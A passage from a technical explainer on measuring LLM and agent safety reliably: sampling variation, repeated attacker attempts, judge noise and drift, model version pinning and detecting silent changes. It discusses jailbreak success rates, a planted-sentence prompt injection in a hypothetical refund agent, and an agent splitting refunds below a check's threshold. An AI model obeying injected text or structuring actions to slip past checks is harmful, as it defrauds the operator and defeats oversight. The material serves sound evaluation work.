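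Larsen then measures how often a single response agrees with the majority of five. For Llama 3.1 8B, it does so in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. With three responses, agreement at temperature 1.0 rises to 94.8%. These figures are slightly too high because the single response is one of the five that make up the majority.

The majority is also an odd standard for safety. If a model refuses a prompt eleven times and answers it fully nine times, the prompt counts as a refusal, and a tester who happens to draw one of the nine answers has made an "error", even though that answer revealed a real danger. One run per scenario gives an unbiased estimate of the average pass rate, since unlucky draws on some scenarios tend to offset lucky draws on others. But it is a poor way to find the scenarios that need fixing, since it would miss about half of the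 refund agent's 24 unstable scenarios.

### What happens when people try again

Users can repeat a request, and attackers certainly will. The formula for an attacker's best of K tries applies to unsafe behaviour of any kind. If each attempt independently ends in a failure, meaning an unsafe answer or action, with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

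If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of failure, the probability of at least one failure in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. That probability passes 50% at the 69th attempt and 95% at about the 300th. A scenario with a 99% pass rate is therefore not safe against someone who can retry it hundreds of times.

The formula requires the probability of failure for a single scenario, but a test usually gives only an average over many. The refund agent fails 7% of runs on average. Putting 7% into the formula suggests that after ten attempts at each scenario, 52% of the scenarios would have failed at least once. The correct figure is 10%, because 360 of the 400 scenarios never fail. The average also doesn't show that 16 scenarios fail on every attempt. To predict the effect of repeated attempts, the shop has to run each scenario several times and estimate its probability separately.

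Larsen's data suggest that an attacker may need little persistence. In 454 combinations of prompt and model, at least one of the 20 responses complied fully. For these combinations, the median expected number of attempts was two, and in 69% of them it was five or fewer. However, they make up 13% of all combinations, and Larsen selected them because they had already failed once.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts stress testing from electronics engineering. The study ran 90 prompts from 18 risk categories on four models at temperature 0, first three times each and then 100 times each. Over three runs, Google's Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989, so they appeared about equally safe. Over 100 runs, Gemma failed at a rate of 19,504 per 100,000 requests and GPT-OSS at a rate of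 7,821.

Broadwater's conclusion that shallow tests hide differences in reliability may well be true, but the number of repeats cannot explain this gap, because more repeats make an average more precise without systematically moving it. The study gives 1 point for a safe answer, half a point for a missing refusal and none for harmful or incoherent text. On that scale, the labels from the long test average 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. Three repeats of the same prompts should have given averages close to those, and chance is very unlikely to have raised both to 0.98 or more. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the way the judge's labels were converted into scores.

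The failure rates also depend heavily on the definition of failure. If only harmful content counts, Gemma fails about 4 times as often as GPT-OSS. If a missing refusal counts too, the ratio is 11, and if incoherent text counts as well, the ratio is 2.5. Broadwater acknowledges this, and also acknowledges assuming that repeated requests fail independently. Repeated requests to one service may share a server or a temporary fault, in which case failures cluster and the usual error margins are too narrow.

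Some attackers want a prompt that works every time. To measure this, Monteuuis and colleagues define Consistency for Attack Success, which counts a prompt as successful only if a judge returns k harmful verdicts in a row. They tested four published attacks on five open models. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, for example from 96% to 80% for the PAIR attack. The drop disappeared when the judge ran at temperature 0, so it came from the judge and is weak evidence about the models under attack.

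They also applied the rule during the attack's search for prompts, so that the attack accepted a prompt only after it had succeeded ten times in a row. This raised the success rate under the ten-verdict rule by 12 to 30 points. The increase makes sense, since a search that stops at the first success will accept many prompts that succeeded by chance. Part of the experiment used only ten prompts, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

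An attack can be dangerous without working consistently. One that works half the time has a 0.1% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, and a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A researcher comparing two attacks may reasonably count only those that succeed all ten times, because this removes flukes. The shop should count any attack that succeeds at least once, because a single successful refund fraud costs it money even if the other nine attempts fail.

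### How agents compound variation

Unlike a chatbot's final reply, an agent's output at each step becomes input for the next. Suppose the refund agent makes 20 model calls in a run, and each has a 2% chance of leading to a different action than in the previous run. The chance that the two runs take different paths is then 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. Similarly, a 0.5% risk of an unsafe action at each step becomes a risk of almost 10% over 20 steps, if the steps are independent.

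The step that decides the verdict may have nothing to do with safety. In the coffee-machine scenario, suppose the model is about equally likely to search for "refund deadline" or "return deadline". One search returns only the refund rules, and the other also returns the product page with the planted sentence. In about half the runs, the model never receives the attack, and the judge records a pass. Someone who reads only the final replies would wrongly conclude that the model sometimes resists the attack and sometimes doesn't.

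*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that long conversations remained highly unreliable at temperature 0, and attributes this to small variations that build up over tokens and turns. Agents' outputs also vary for reasons that no sampling setting affects, such as changing search results, tool timeouts, and the date in the prompt. If any of these changes the input, even a batch-invariant server may return a different output.

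Runs that take different paths can also reach the same verdict. Two runs that search with different words may find the same rule and end with the same refusal, and a policy check can stop an improper refund however the model arrived at it. The 33% figure is therefore the chance of a different path, and the chance of a different verdict is usually lower. Running the scenario repeatedly is the only way to find out how much lower.

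### Whether temperature 0 solves the problem

An engineer might reply that setting the temperature to 0, and using batch-invariant kernels if necessary, will give each scenario one output and one verdict.

In Larsen's study, setting the temperature to 0 cut the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 23.6% to 5.1%, and one response per prompt was nearly as good as five. But this setting alone doesn't make outputs identical on a shared server, and the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI no longer accept it.

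Suppose the engineer gets perfect repeatability anyway. On one scenario, the model gives a probability of 51% to a token that leads to a refusal and 49% to one that leads to an improper refund. At temperature 0 it refuses every time, so the test records a pass, and repeating it a hundred times won't reveal how close the two probabilities are. If the shop's customers use the agent at a higher temperature, nearly half of such requests will end in a refund. Even at temperature 0, a slightly different wording of the request may lead to a refund.

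Temperature 0 is not reliably the cautious choice either. In Broadwater's study, GPT-OSS-20B failed about 8% of the time at temperature 0 and about 3% at 0.8, and most of the failures at temperature 0 were incoherent text. Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance at temperature 1.0, though this may only mean that the models' answers were too muddled to be useful. A test should use the settings that customers get.

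Testers who run a model themselves can sample randomly and still get repeatable outputs. vLLM supports batch invariance at temperatures above 0 with a fixed seed, so a tester can run each scenario with 20 different seeds and record them. The 20 outputs show how the model's behaviour varies, and anyone with the same hardware, software and inputs can reproduce each one. With a hosted model, the tester has to average over repeated runs instead. Yuan and colleagues recommend this, and their results suggest that it works. For one model on the 30 competition problems, averaging over 64 runs instead of 16 reduced the spread between set-ups from 1.7 percentage points to 0.4.

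## How the judge changes the score

The refund agent's pass rate could change even if its outputs were exactly the same every month, because a judge labels them. The judge may label the same output differently each time (noise), or somebody may replace or adjust the judge between measurements (drift). Noise makes a single month's pass rate less precise, while drift can produce a trend that has nothing to do with the agent.

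The shop's database check has practically no noise, but it can't detect whether a reply reveals another customer's address. Suppose the shop also has a language model read every trace, and a run passes only if both the check and the model pass it.

### Different labels for the same output

Tamba tested the judge in aisev, the open-source test code of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The code called its judge without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider silently applied its default temperature of 1.0. Tamba made 690 calls to models from two providers, using seven items near the pass-fail threshold. Over 20 identical runs, the labels for a single item disagreed up to about 50% of the time, as often as random labels would. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the disagreement, but the labels for one or two of the seven items still varied even when a top-k of 1 forced greedy decoding.

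Seven items are enough to prove that the problem exists in real safety-testing code, but not to measure how common it is. Tamba's items were borderline, so they are a poor guide to the share of unstable labels in a whole test. Even among borderline items, two unstable labels out of seven are compatible with a true share anywhere from 4% to 71%.

Some of the newest models don't accept a temperature setting. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models, warns that temperature settings for that model "will be ignored". A harness that sets the temperature to 0 would then run without an error, so a tester may not notice that the setting had no effect.

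*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how often verdicts flip in a much larger experiment, though it tested the quality of answers rather than their safety. Four judges compared stored answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer, ten times each at temperature 0. The flip rate, meaning the average share of pairs of runs with different verdicts on the same item, ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was about 5%, with the flips concentrated in roughly an eighth of the items. Gemini picked the same top models in all ten runs, whereas the noisier Sonnet judges often changed their top three or top five. Testers therefore have to measure the noise of the particular judge they use.

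When failures are rare, the judge's errors in the two directions don't cancel out in the total. Suppose 28 of the shop's 400 runs are truly unsafe and the judge has a 2% chance of mislabeling any run. On average, it will wrongly fail about 7.4 of the 372 safe runs and wrongly pass about 0.6 of the 28 unsafe ones. The shop will report about 35 failures instead of 28, which exceeds its 7% limit.

Labelling each run three times and taking the majority would cut the 2% error to about 0.1%, if the errors were independent. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, recommend repeating and averaging for safety judges whose votes change at temperature 0. They also note that a changed vote may mean the judge rates two answers as about equally safe, so an unstable label is a useful sign that a person should read the trace. Averaging also seems to preserve the information in noisy scores.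 *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) found that the typical spread of five scores for one response rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1.0, but the average scores ranked the responses equally well at both temperatures.

Repeating the judgment doesn't correct mistakes that the judge makes every time. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) took one, three and five votes per item from a small Qwen model on a deliberately difficult test. Accuracy only rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, because the votes were usually wrong together. To find such mistakes, the shop needs labels from somebody else.

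### Agreement on rare failures

Suppose an experienced employee reads all 400 January traces without seeing the judge's labels. The employee and the judge each mark 28 runs as failed, so both arrive at a pass rate of 93%.

| | Employee: pass | Employee: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 354 | 18 |
| Judge: fail | 18 | 10 |

The judge missed 18 of the 28 runs that the employee considers unsafe, although the two agree on 364 of 400 runs, or 91%. A judge that passed every run would miss all 28 but agree with the employee more often, on 93% of runs.

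Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two people would agree if they kept their numbers of passes and failures but assigned them to runs at random. Here both would pass a given run with probability 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.865 and both would fail it with probability 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.005, for a total of 0.870. Kappa is then (0.91 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.31. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the judge that passes everything. Two judges in Larsen's study agreed slightly less often, on 89.0% of labels, but had a kappa of 0.62, which implies a chance agreement of only about 71%.

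Whether 0.62 is good depends on how well people agree. Yang and colleagues compared their best judges with human labellers on two datasets. On one, the judge reached 0.75 and the humans 0.92, so the judge had room to improve. On the other, the judge reached 0.62 and the humans only 0.56, which suggests the task was ambiguous.

Kappa also depends on how common unsafe runs are. A judge that catches 90% of unsafe runs and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones has a kappa of 0.67 if 7% of runs are unsafe, and 0.85 if half of them are. The shop should therefore publish the four counts along with kappa, so that readers can see how many unsafe runs the judge missed.

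The counts also affect how many traces a person should read. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 examples by hand for every new attack or defence. A random sample of 100 of the shop's runs would contain about seven failures, and a judge that misses one failure in five would have a 21% chance of labelling all seven correctly. The sample should therefore include many more failures than a random one would, as well as passes that someone suspects are mislabelled.

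### When the judge is replaced

The clearest historical case of drift involves Perspective API, a Google service that estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. Researchers used it for years to measure how often language models produce abuse, usually counting a text as toxic if it scored above 0.5. Google retrained the classifier from time to time, did not announce every update, and offered no way to call an older version.

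In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) sent old texts through the service again. They began with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 prompts with scores from 2020 or earlier. In February 2023, the service rated 11,676 of the same prompts toxic, down from 21,744. This is a drop of 46%, but the paper reports it as 49%. Only 232 prompts had moved from non-toxic to toxic.

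Many researchers had copied scores from earlier papers and run the classifier only on their own models' outputs. A new method could then look better than its rivals just because it was scored with a more lenient version of the classifier. Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the published outputs of UDDIA, a recent method for reducing toxicity. Its expected maximum toxicity (the highest score among 25 outputs for each prompt, averaged over prompts) fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. Yet UDDIA compared less favorably with older methods than before, because their scores had also changed, by different amounts.

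They also re-scored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a benchmark that adds new models over time. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, sometimes very slightly, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models hardly moved, so the overall pattern stayed the same, but the old scores could easily have misled a reader choosing between two models in the middle of the table.

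Perspective API scores will soon be even harder to check. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) describe the service as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement, but it will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Users will get no direct help moving to a replacement. From January 2027, nobody outside Google will be able to re-score anything with any version of it.

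Language models have largely taken over the job, and they change version too. A tester might expect a newer judge to be stricter, or at least better. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this with old and new versions of three open models, which scored the same research proposals with the same prompt. The results differed in kind as well as in size:

- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation.
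- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so adding or subtracting a constant could not make the two comparable.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each, so someone reading a few of them would have noticed nothing wrong.

After the Mistral update, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were new to that group, but a dashboard with only the average score would have shown a moderate rise. The same Mistral version still separated good from bad in a code review test, so a judge that works in one field needs a separate check in another.

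Other studies also show that the direction of a change is hard to predict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of model versions as markers of school essays. Two successive updates of Claude Sonnet shifted its severity in opposite directions, first by 45 points and then by 133. Yang and colleagues found no reliable difference in accuracy between successive releases of the MiniMax models. None of these studies tested safety judges, but a safety judge is the same kind of model with different instructions, so updates probably affect its scores unpredictably too.

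### How to change a judge

If the shop simply switches to a new judge in March, nobody will be able to compare the March scores with February's. The shop can avoid this with some preparation.

1. **Freeze the judge.** The shop fixes the snapshot, the prompt, the settings, and the code that extracts a label from the judge's answer. Model weights on its own machines are the safest choice, because a hosted snapshot lasts only as long as the provider keeps it. Ayyagari had planned to compare two Gemini Pro versions, but the platform withdrew the older one during the study.
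2. **Store each verdict in full.** For every label, the shop keeps the exact input, the judge's version and settings, the date, and the raw answer. Yang and colleagues learned the value of this from their own experiment, in which pairs of judges debated their verdicts. Accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points, but their software had recorded "A" whenever it could not read a judge's first answer, and they had not kept the raw answers. They therefore couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.
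3. **Keep a reference set.** This is a fixed collection of traces with human labels, which the shop never uses to tune the judge's prompt. The current judge labels it at regular intervals. Since the traces and the human labels stay the same, only a change in the judge can shift the results beyond ordinary noise.
4. **Compare the old and new judges on the reference set.** The shop does this while both are still available, and labels each trace several times to separate a change of version from noise.
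5. **Re-score the old outputs.** The new judge labels the stored traces from January and February, and the shop publishes the new figures beside the old ones, with the date of each scoring.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested a reference set of this kind on a switch from one Gemini model to another and detected the change in all 60 trials. A common alternative to Li's statistical test compares recent labels with the human ones after every new observation and raises an alarm whenever the difference is significant at the 5% level. In Li's experiment, this gave a false alarm in 75% of trials where nothing had changed, because each check was another chance for error. Checking once a month causes the same problem to a lesser degree. Li's test allows for any number of checks.

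For the fourth step, Zhang and Yang propose a check with about 200 calls. Under their rule, the tester rejects the new judge if more than half of its scores have the same value or if it barely separates good items from bad ones. If the order of items has changed more than it does when one version scores them repeatedly, the tester re-scores everything or keeps the old judge. If only the general level of the scores has moved, a numerical correction may be enough. The thresholds are conventions that they chose after seeing some of their data, though the rule also gave sensible diagnoses for two later pairs of models.

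A correction formula can adjust the shop's total, but it can't identify which pass labels should now be fail labels, so the shop should re-score. It should also be careful about generalising from a small reference set. When Zhang and Yang moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, 12.5% of their 48 reference items crossed the cut-off, compared with 33% of the wider pool.

Re-scoring is usually cheap. Li's more expensive judge cost about 0.16 cents per item. At that price, re-scoring a year of the shop's tests (4,800 runs) would cost less than $8. Agent traces are far longer than Li's items, but even at 50 times the price it would cost under $400. However, the shop can only re-score runs whose traces it has kept. Pozzobon and colleagues could only study papers whose outputs had been released or shared with them, and they advise treating all other old toxicity scores as out of date. For benchmarks such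 as HELM, they recommend re-scoring a control set whenever a new model is added, and re-scoring every model if the control set's results have changed.

### Whether a frozen judge preserves its mistakes

A frozen judge repeats its mistakes every month. The usual argument for not improving it is that a constant error does little harm to a comparison. A scale that always reads 200 grams too high still shows whether someone has lost weight.

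But a judge's error can change, because it depends on what the judge reads. Suppose the shop's judging model and database program both overlook split refunds because each payment is under $100. In January the agent never splits refunds, so this gap doesn't affect the score. If in February the agent starts to split large refunds instead of making improper single payments, the judge catches fewer of the agent's failures, and the pass rate rises even though the agent is no safer.

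Beyer and colleagues re-analysed a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts and found that an automated judge had underrated the safety of both models, but Claude's by more than twice as much. The judge rated about 88% of o1's responses and about 79% of Claude's as safe. If the two models were equally safe, a gap that large would occur with a probability of only about 0.004. With human labels, the rates were 92% and 90%, and the probability was 0.38. In a separate comparison on 5.27 million outputs, two widely used judges gave attack success rates that differed by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks and hardly at all for others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,642 human-verified labels, concludes that the usual checks on safety judges don't allow for differences between the models, attacks and topics that the judges are later used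 on.

Freezing the judge is therefore not enough, as the critics say. Whenever the agent changes substantially, a person has to label a new sample of its outputs, because the old reference set contains only the old agent's behaviour. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) also recommends continual re-validation, but because providers may retire or update a judge without notice.

Leaving the judge unfrozen would not solve the problem, though. An unannounced update might fix the split-refund mistake, leave it alone or add another, and the shop would see only a jump in the pass rate. With a frozen judge and stored traces, the shop can choose when to correct the mistake and then relabel the traces back to January. If the mistake is dangerous, the shop should use the corrected judge for release decisions at once. It can still run the old judge on the same traces for a few months to keep the series comparable.

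## Whether the system tested is still the system in use

With a frozen judge and stored traces, the shop can establish how its agent behaved in January. The January result of 93.0% is evidence about the agent customers use in June only if nothing relevant has changed in between. The shop's staff can list their own changes, but they usually can't list the model provider's, and the model name in their code may stay the same even when the provider changes the model.

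### What counts as the same system

The refund agent has several layers, and the shop controls only some of them.

| Layer | Example of a change | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training against a new attack | Provider |
| Numerical precision | Storing the weights in fewer bits to save memory (quantization) | Provider, or another company that hosts the model |
| System prompt | An instruction to be more generous to unhappy customers | Shop |
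| Classifiers | A stricter filter on requests or replies | Provider |
| Retrieval | An edited refund rule or a new search method | Shop |
| Routing | Sending some requests to differently configured servers | Provider |
| Tools and policy rules | A limit of $50 instead of $100 for automatic refunds | Shop |

Abraham and Bucknall also count how people access a model as part of the system, because a provider's chatbot and its programming interface (API) can differ in version, system prompt or filters.

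An old test result still applies if nothing has changed that could plausibly alter the behaviour it measured, or if somebody has tested the effect of what did change. Requiring every layer to be bit-for-bit identical would be too strict, because a provider that updates its serving software weekly would invalidate every result each time. New serving software mostly affects rounding, so the shop could rerun a sample of scenarios several times and check that the pass rate is within its usual margin. New weights, a new system prompt or new refund rules can alter the agent's decisions directly, so after any of these changes the shop should treat January's figure as out of date until it has rerun the whole test.

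Even a change that looks safer needs a test. If the shop lowers its limit to $50, the policy check will no longer permit the three refunds of $80 in the coffee-machine scenario, but an agent that follows the planted sentence might make five refunds of $48 instead. A change to one tool can also affect how the agent uses another. The harness sends all the tool descriptions to the model, so rewording the email tool's description could affect how the agent handles refunds.

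*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) calls a safety claim "bound" if a later reader can trace the identifier in the claim back to the configuration that was tested. An unbound claim may be true of some system, but readers can't tell which one.

### Aliases, snapshots and content hashes

An alias is a model name that the provider may point to different versions over time, while a snapshot's identifier always points to the same version. A content hash is a short string computed from the model's files, and changing a single bit of those files changes the string.

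Ristea and Mavroudis compare model aliases and snapshots with the references in Git, the program most programmers use to track versions of their code. A branch moves with every new edit, as an alias does. A tag is supposed to mark a fixed release, but somebody can move it, so it is only as reliable as the people who maintain it. The same is true of a snapshot, because customers have only the provider's word that it stays fixed. A commit hash is computed from the content itself, so it cannot refer to anything else.

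A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, while the similar-looking claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version. OpenAI uses the word "snapshot" more loosely. Its *Changelog* (2026) applies the word to chat-latest, which OpenAI promises to update regularly and released or updated four times between May and August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the undated name gpt-6-astra as both the only snapshot and the only alias.

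An alias can cover very different systems. Abraham and Bucknall checked DeepSeek's release notes and found that the alias deepseek-chat covered ten releases in 19 months. DeepSeek announced these releases, so they were not silent updates, which are changes that alter a system's behaviour and are not publicly tied to a version and a date. A test report that gives both the alias and the date may therefore still be traceable, but one that gives only "deepseek-chat" could refer to any of ten systems.

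Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a content hash and keeps old versions available. A tester who records the hash can request exactly the same version later. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other companies they examined, but Replicate's example shows that the practice is technically possible. But the hash covers only the files used to compute it, so the shop would still have to record its own system prompt, documents and policy rules. A customer who receives only text from a server also has to trust that the host is running the version the hash identifies.

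### What outsiders can verify

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard of nine companies that serve their own models and seven that host models from several developers. They scored the hosts on four questions and the other companies on 29, such as whether customers can pin a version and whether the provider announces changes in behaviour. They counted only what an outsider could observe in public documents, terms of service and ordinary API responses. For each score they saved the source, the date and the exact passage, and they used archived web pages to reconstruct earlier documentation. When every provider scored zero on a question, they searched for counterexamples.

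| Among the nine providers | Number |
|---|---|
| Offer identifiers with a version or date | 9 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 |
| Document a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| Publish which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Name the exact snapshot that they evaluated | 1 |
| Let an outsider link an API response to the evaluation of the model that produced it | 0 |

Anthropic is the only provider that names the evaluated snapshot, and it does so only partially. Some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest among several internal versions, including versions without safeguards, so they don't describe the model on sale.

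The more common problem is that published scores can't be matched to a specific version of the model, as with OpenAI's GPT-5. Its system card, a report on the model's safety tests, gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers could call a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores. An auditor who tests the dated snapshot and gets a worse result cannot tell whether OpenAI's figure was wrong or came from a different version.

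The system can also differ between hosts. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq doesn't disclose the precision it uses for the same model. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API lacks. A safety score from one host is therefore weak evidence about a model with the same name on another.

One person assigned all the scores. The second author audited whether the evidence supported them but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would have disagreed. This uncertainty matters more for the ranking, in which OpenAI came first with 23 of 37 points and Meta last with 8, than for the zero in the last row, which a single counterexample would refute. A low score means only that outsiders cannot check something, since the provider may keep excellent records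 internally.

### Three faults behind unchanged names

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the company's serving infrastructure in August 2025. None of them involved a new model, so a pinned snapshot would not have protected the shop.

- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change in load balancing on 29 August made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share was 16%.
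- **Corrupted output.** On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some servers, which then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. The fault affected three models and lasted until 2 September.
- **A compiler fault.** New code for selecting tokens exposed an error in the program that translates code for Google's TPU chips. For certain batch sizes, the software could lose the most probable token altogether. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on two other models.

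The misrouting also affected users unevenly because a conversation tended to stay on the server that first received it. Some users got many bad replies while others noticed nothing. On Amazon's platform, the misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%. Of 400 separate test requests to Anthropic's own API, about three would have gone to the wrong servers in early August and about 64 in the worst hour.

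Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The postmortem covers the quality of replies and contains no safety results, so it is not evidence that the faults made Claude less safe. But it shows that the same weights, under the same name, can give noticeably different replies for weeks before the provider finds out why.

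Anthropic promises in its current documentation not to change the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change and occasionally affect its behaviour. For a tester, the safety classifiers are an odd exception, because the results of a test of harmful requests may depend on them as much as on the weights. OpenAI also changes systems without renaming them. In February 2026 it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster with new serving software and unchanged weights, and in March it corrected the image-reading component of GPT-5.4. It announced both changes with their dates, but each name now refers to more than one version of the system.

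### How outsiders detect a change

The simplest solution would be for the provider to label every response with the configuration that produced it. OpenAI tried something like this with a field called system_fingerprint. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these labels for six model names between March and May 2026, always with the same prompt, seed and temperature. Even the most stable snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, returned 37 different labels, and the most common one appeared in only 18.8% of responses. OpenAI has never documented exactly what the label covers, so it may vary with the server even if the model behaves the same. Either way, a label that changes this often can't be used to detect a change in the model, and OpenAI has since deprecated it.

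*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own probabilities instead. Some APIs return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These values fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so a single difference does not prove that the model has changed, but their averages are quite stable.

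1. The tester sends the prompt "x" several times, asks for one token of output, and saves the log-probabilities.
2. For each token, the tester averages its log-probability over the responses. If a token is missing from a response, it gets the lowest value in that response.
3. The tester does the same at a later date and computes the average difference between the two sets:

   S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

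Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token i, and n is the number of tokens.
4. To test whether S is larger than chance would produce, the tester pools all the responses, splits them at random into two equal groups, and recomputes S. The tester repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of splits whose S is at least as large as the original.

Suppose three tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.5, −1.6 and −2.3 in January and −0.7, −1.3 and −2.4 in June. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so their mean, S, is 0.2. If only one in a thousand random splits of the combined January and June samples gives an S at least that large, the model's output distribution has almost certainly changed.

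To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models, for instance by training them on a few more examples or deleting some weights. Given an altered and an unaltered model, S was higher for the altered one about 92% of the time. The equivalent figure for a test with 100 algebra questions was 88%, and the margins of error overlap, so the method's clearest advantage is its lower price. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking one model every hour for a year costs $0.14 with log-probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

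They then polled 189 endpoints (models as served by a particular provider) every hour for over four months. Because they had no record of when real changes occurred, they set a strict alarm that went off only when S exceeded 1.0 (meaning that probabilities had shifted by a factor of about 2.7 on average) and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean. This alarm will miss many of the small changes that the method can detect in the laboratory.

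The alarm still went off 37 times, and 34 of these suspected changes affected models with public weights. Most of the endpoints served such models, but that explains only part of the difference. The other three suspected changes match the counts for Azure and xAI. If the closed models were those served by Azure, xAI and OpenAI, the rate was about 1.1 suspected changes per endpoint per year for open models and 0.3 for closed ones. A host can change the precision or software with which it serves a model even when the weights are public. OpenAI's 19 endpoints triggered no alarms, which suggests that the constant variation in its fingerprint labels need not reflect large changes in the models.

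None of the four providers that Chauvin and colleagues contacted confirmed a change. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. At least one alarm probably reflected a trivial change, since the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

The method also depends on log-probabilities, which many providers withhold. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned them, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't support them. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use only output tokens instead. They search for short prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely. At a very low temperature, a tiny change in the model can change which of the two it outputs, so testers can detect small changes using the same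 near-ties that make safety tests hard to repeat. The researchers found suitable prompts for most of the 131 endpoints they tried. But the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic don't accept a low temperature, so testers of those models have to compare ordinary replies, which is slower. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) does this with a fixed set of prompts.

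All these methods assume that the provider isn't trying to deceive the tester. A dishonest provider could recognise the test prompts and answer them with the old model. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stronger safeguard, cryptographic attestation, in which a protected part of the server's hardware signs each response together with a record of the weights and configuration that produced it. Attestation requires the provider to cooperate, and it needs equipment that commercial services have not yet built at scale.

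### Whether a detected change affects safety

An alarm shows that the distribution of outputs has changed, but not whether the system has become more or less safe. A new rounding method could shift the log-probabilities for "x" without changing any refund decisions. A provider could also remove a safety classifier that runs outside the model, and the log-probabilities would stay the same. An hourly request would not reliably catch a fault like Anthropic's in its early stage. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, there is an 82% chance that none of the 24 requests in a day will reach them. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers also make undocumented changes to default prompts and sampling settings, so a real difference doesn't reveal its cause.

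Finding out whether safety has changed requires running a safety test on both versions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early comparison, tests the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Its safety test uses 100 questions that the models were not supposed to answer, first in plain form and then inside a popular jailbreak, a prompt that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot.

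| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: code that runs as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-4: code that runs after removal of extra text | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-4: plain sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4: sensitive questions answered under the jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5: plain sensitive questions answered | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5: sensitive questions answered under the jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

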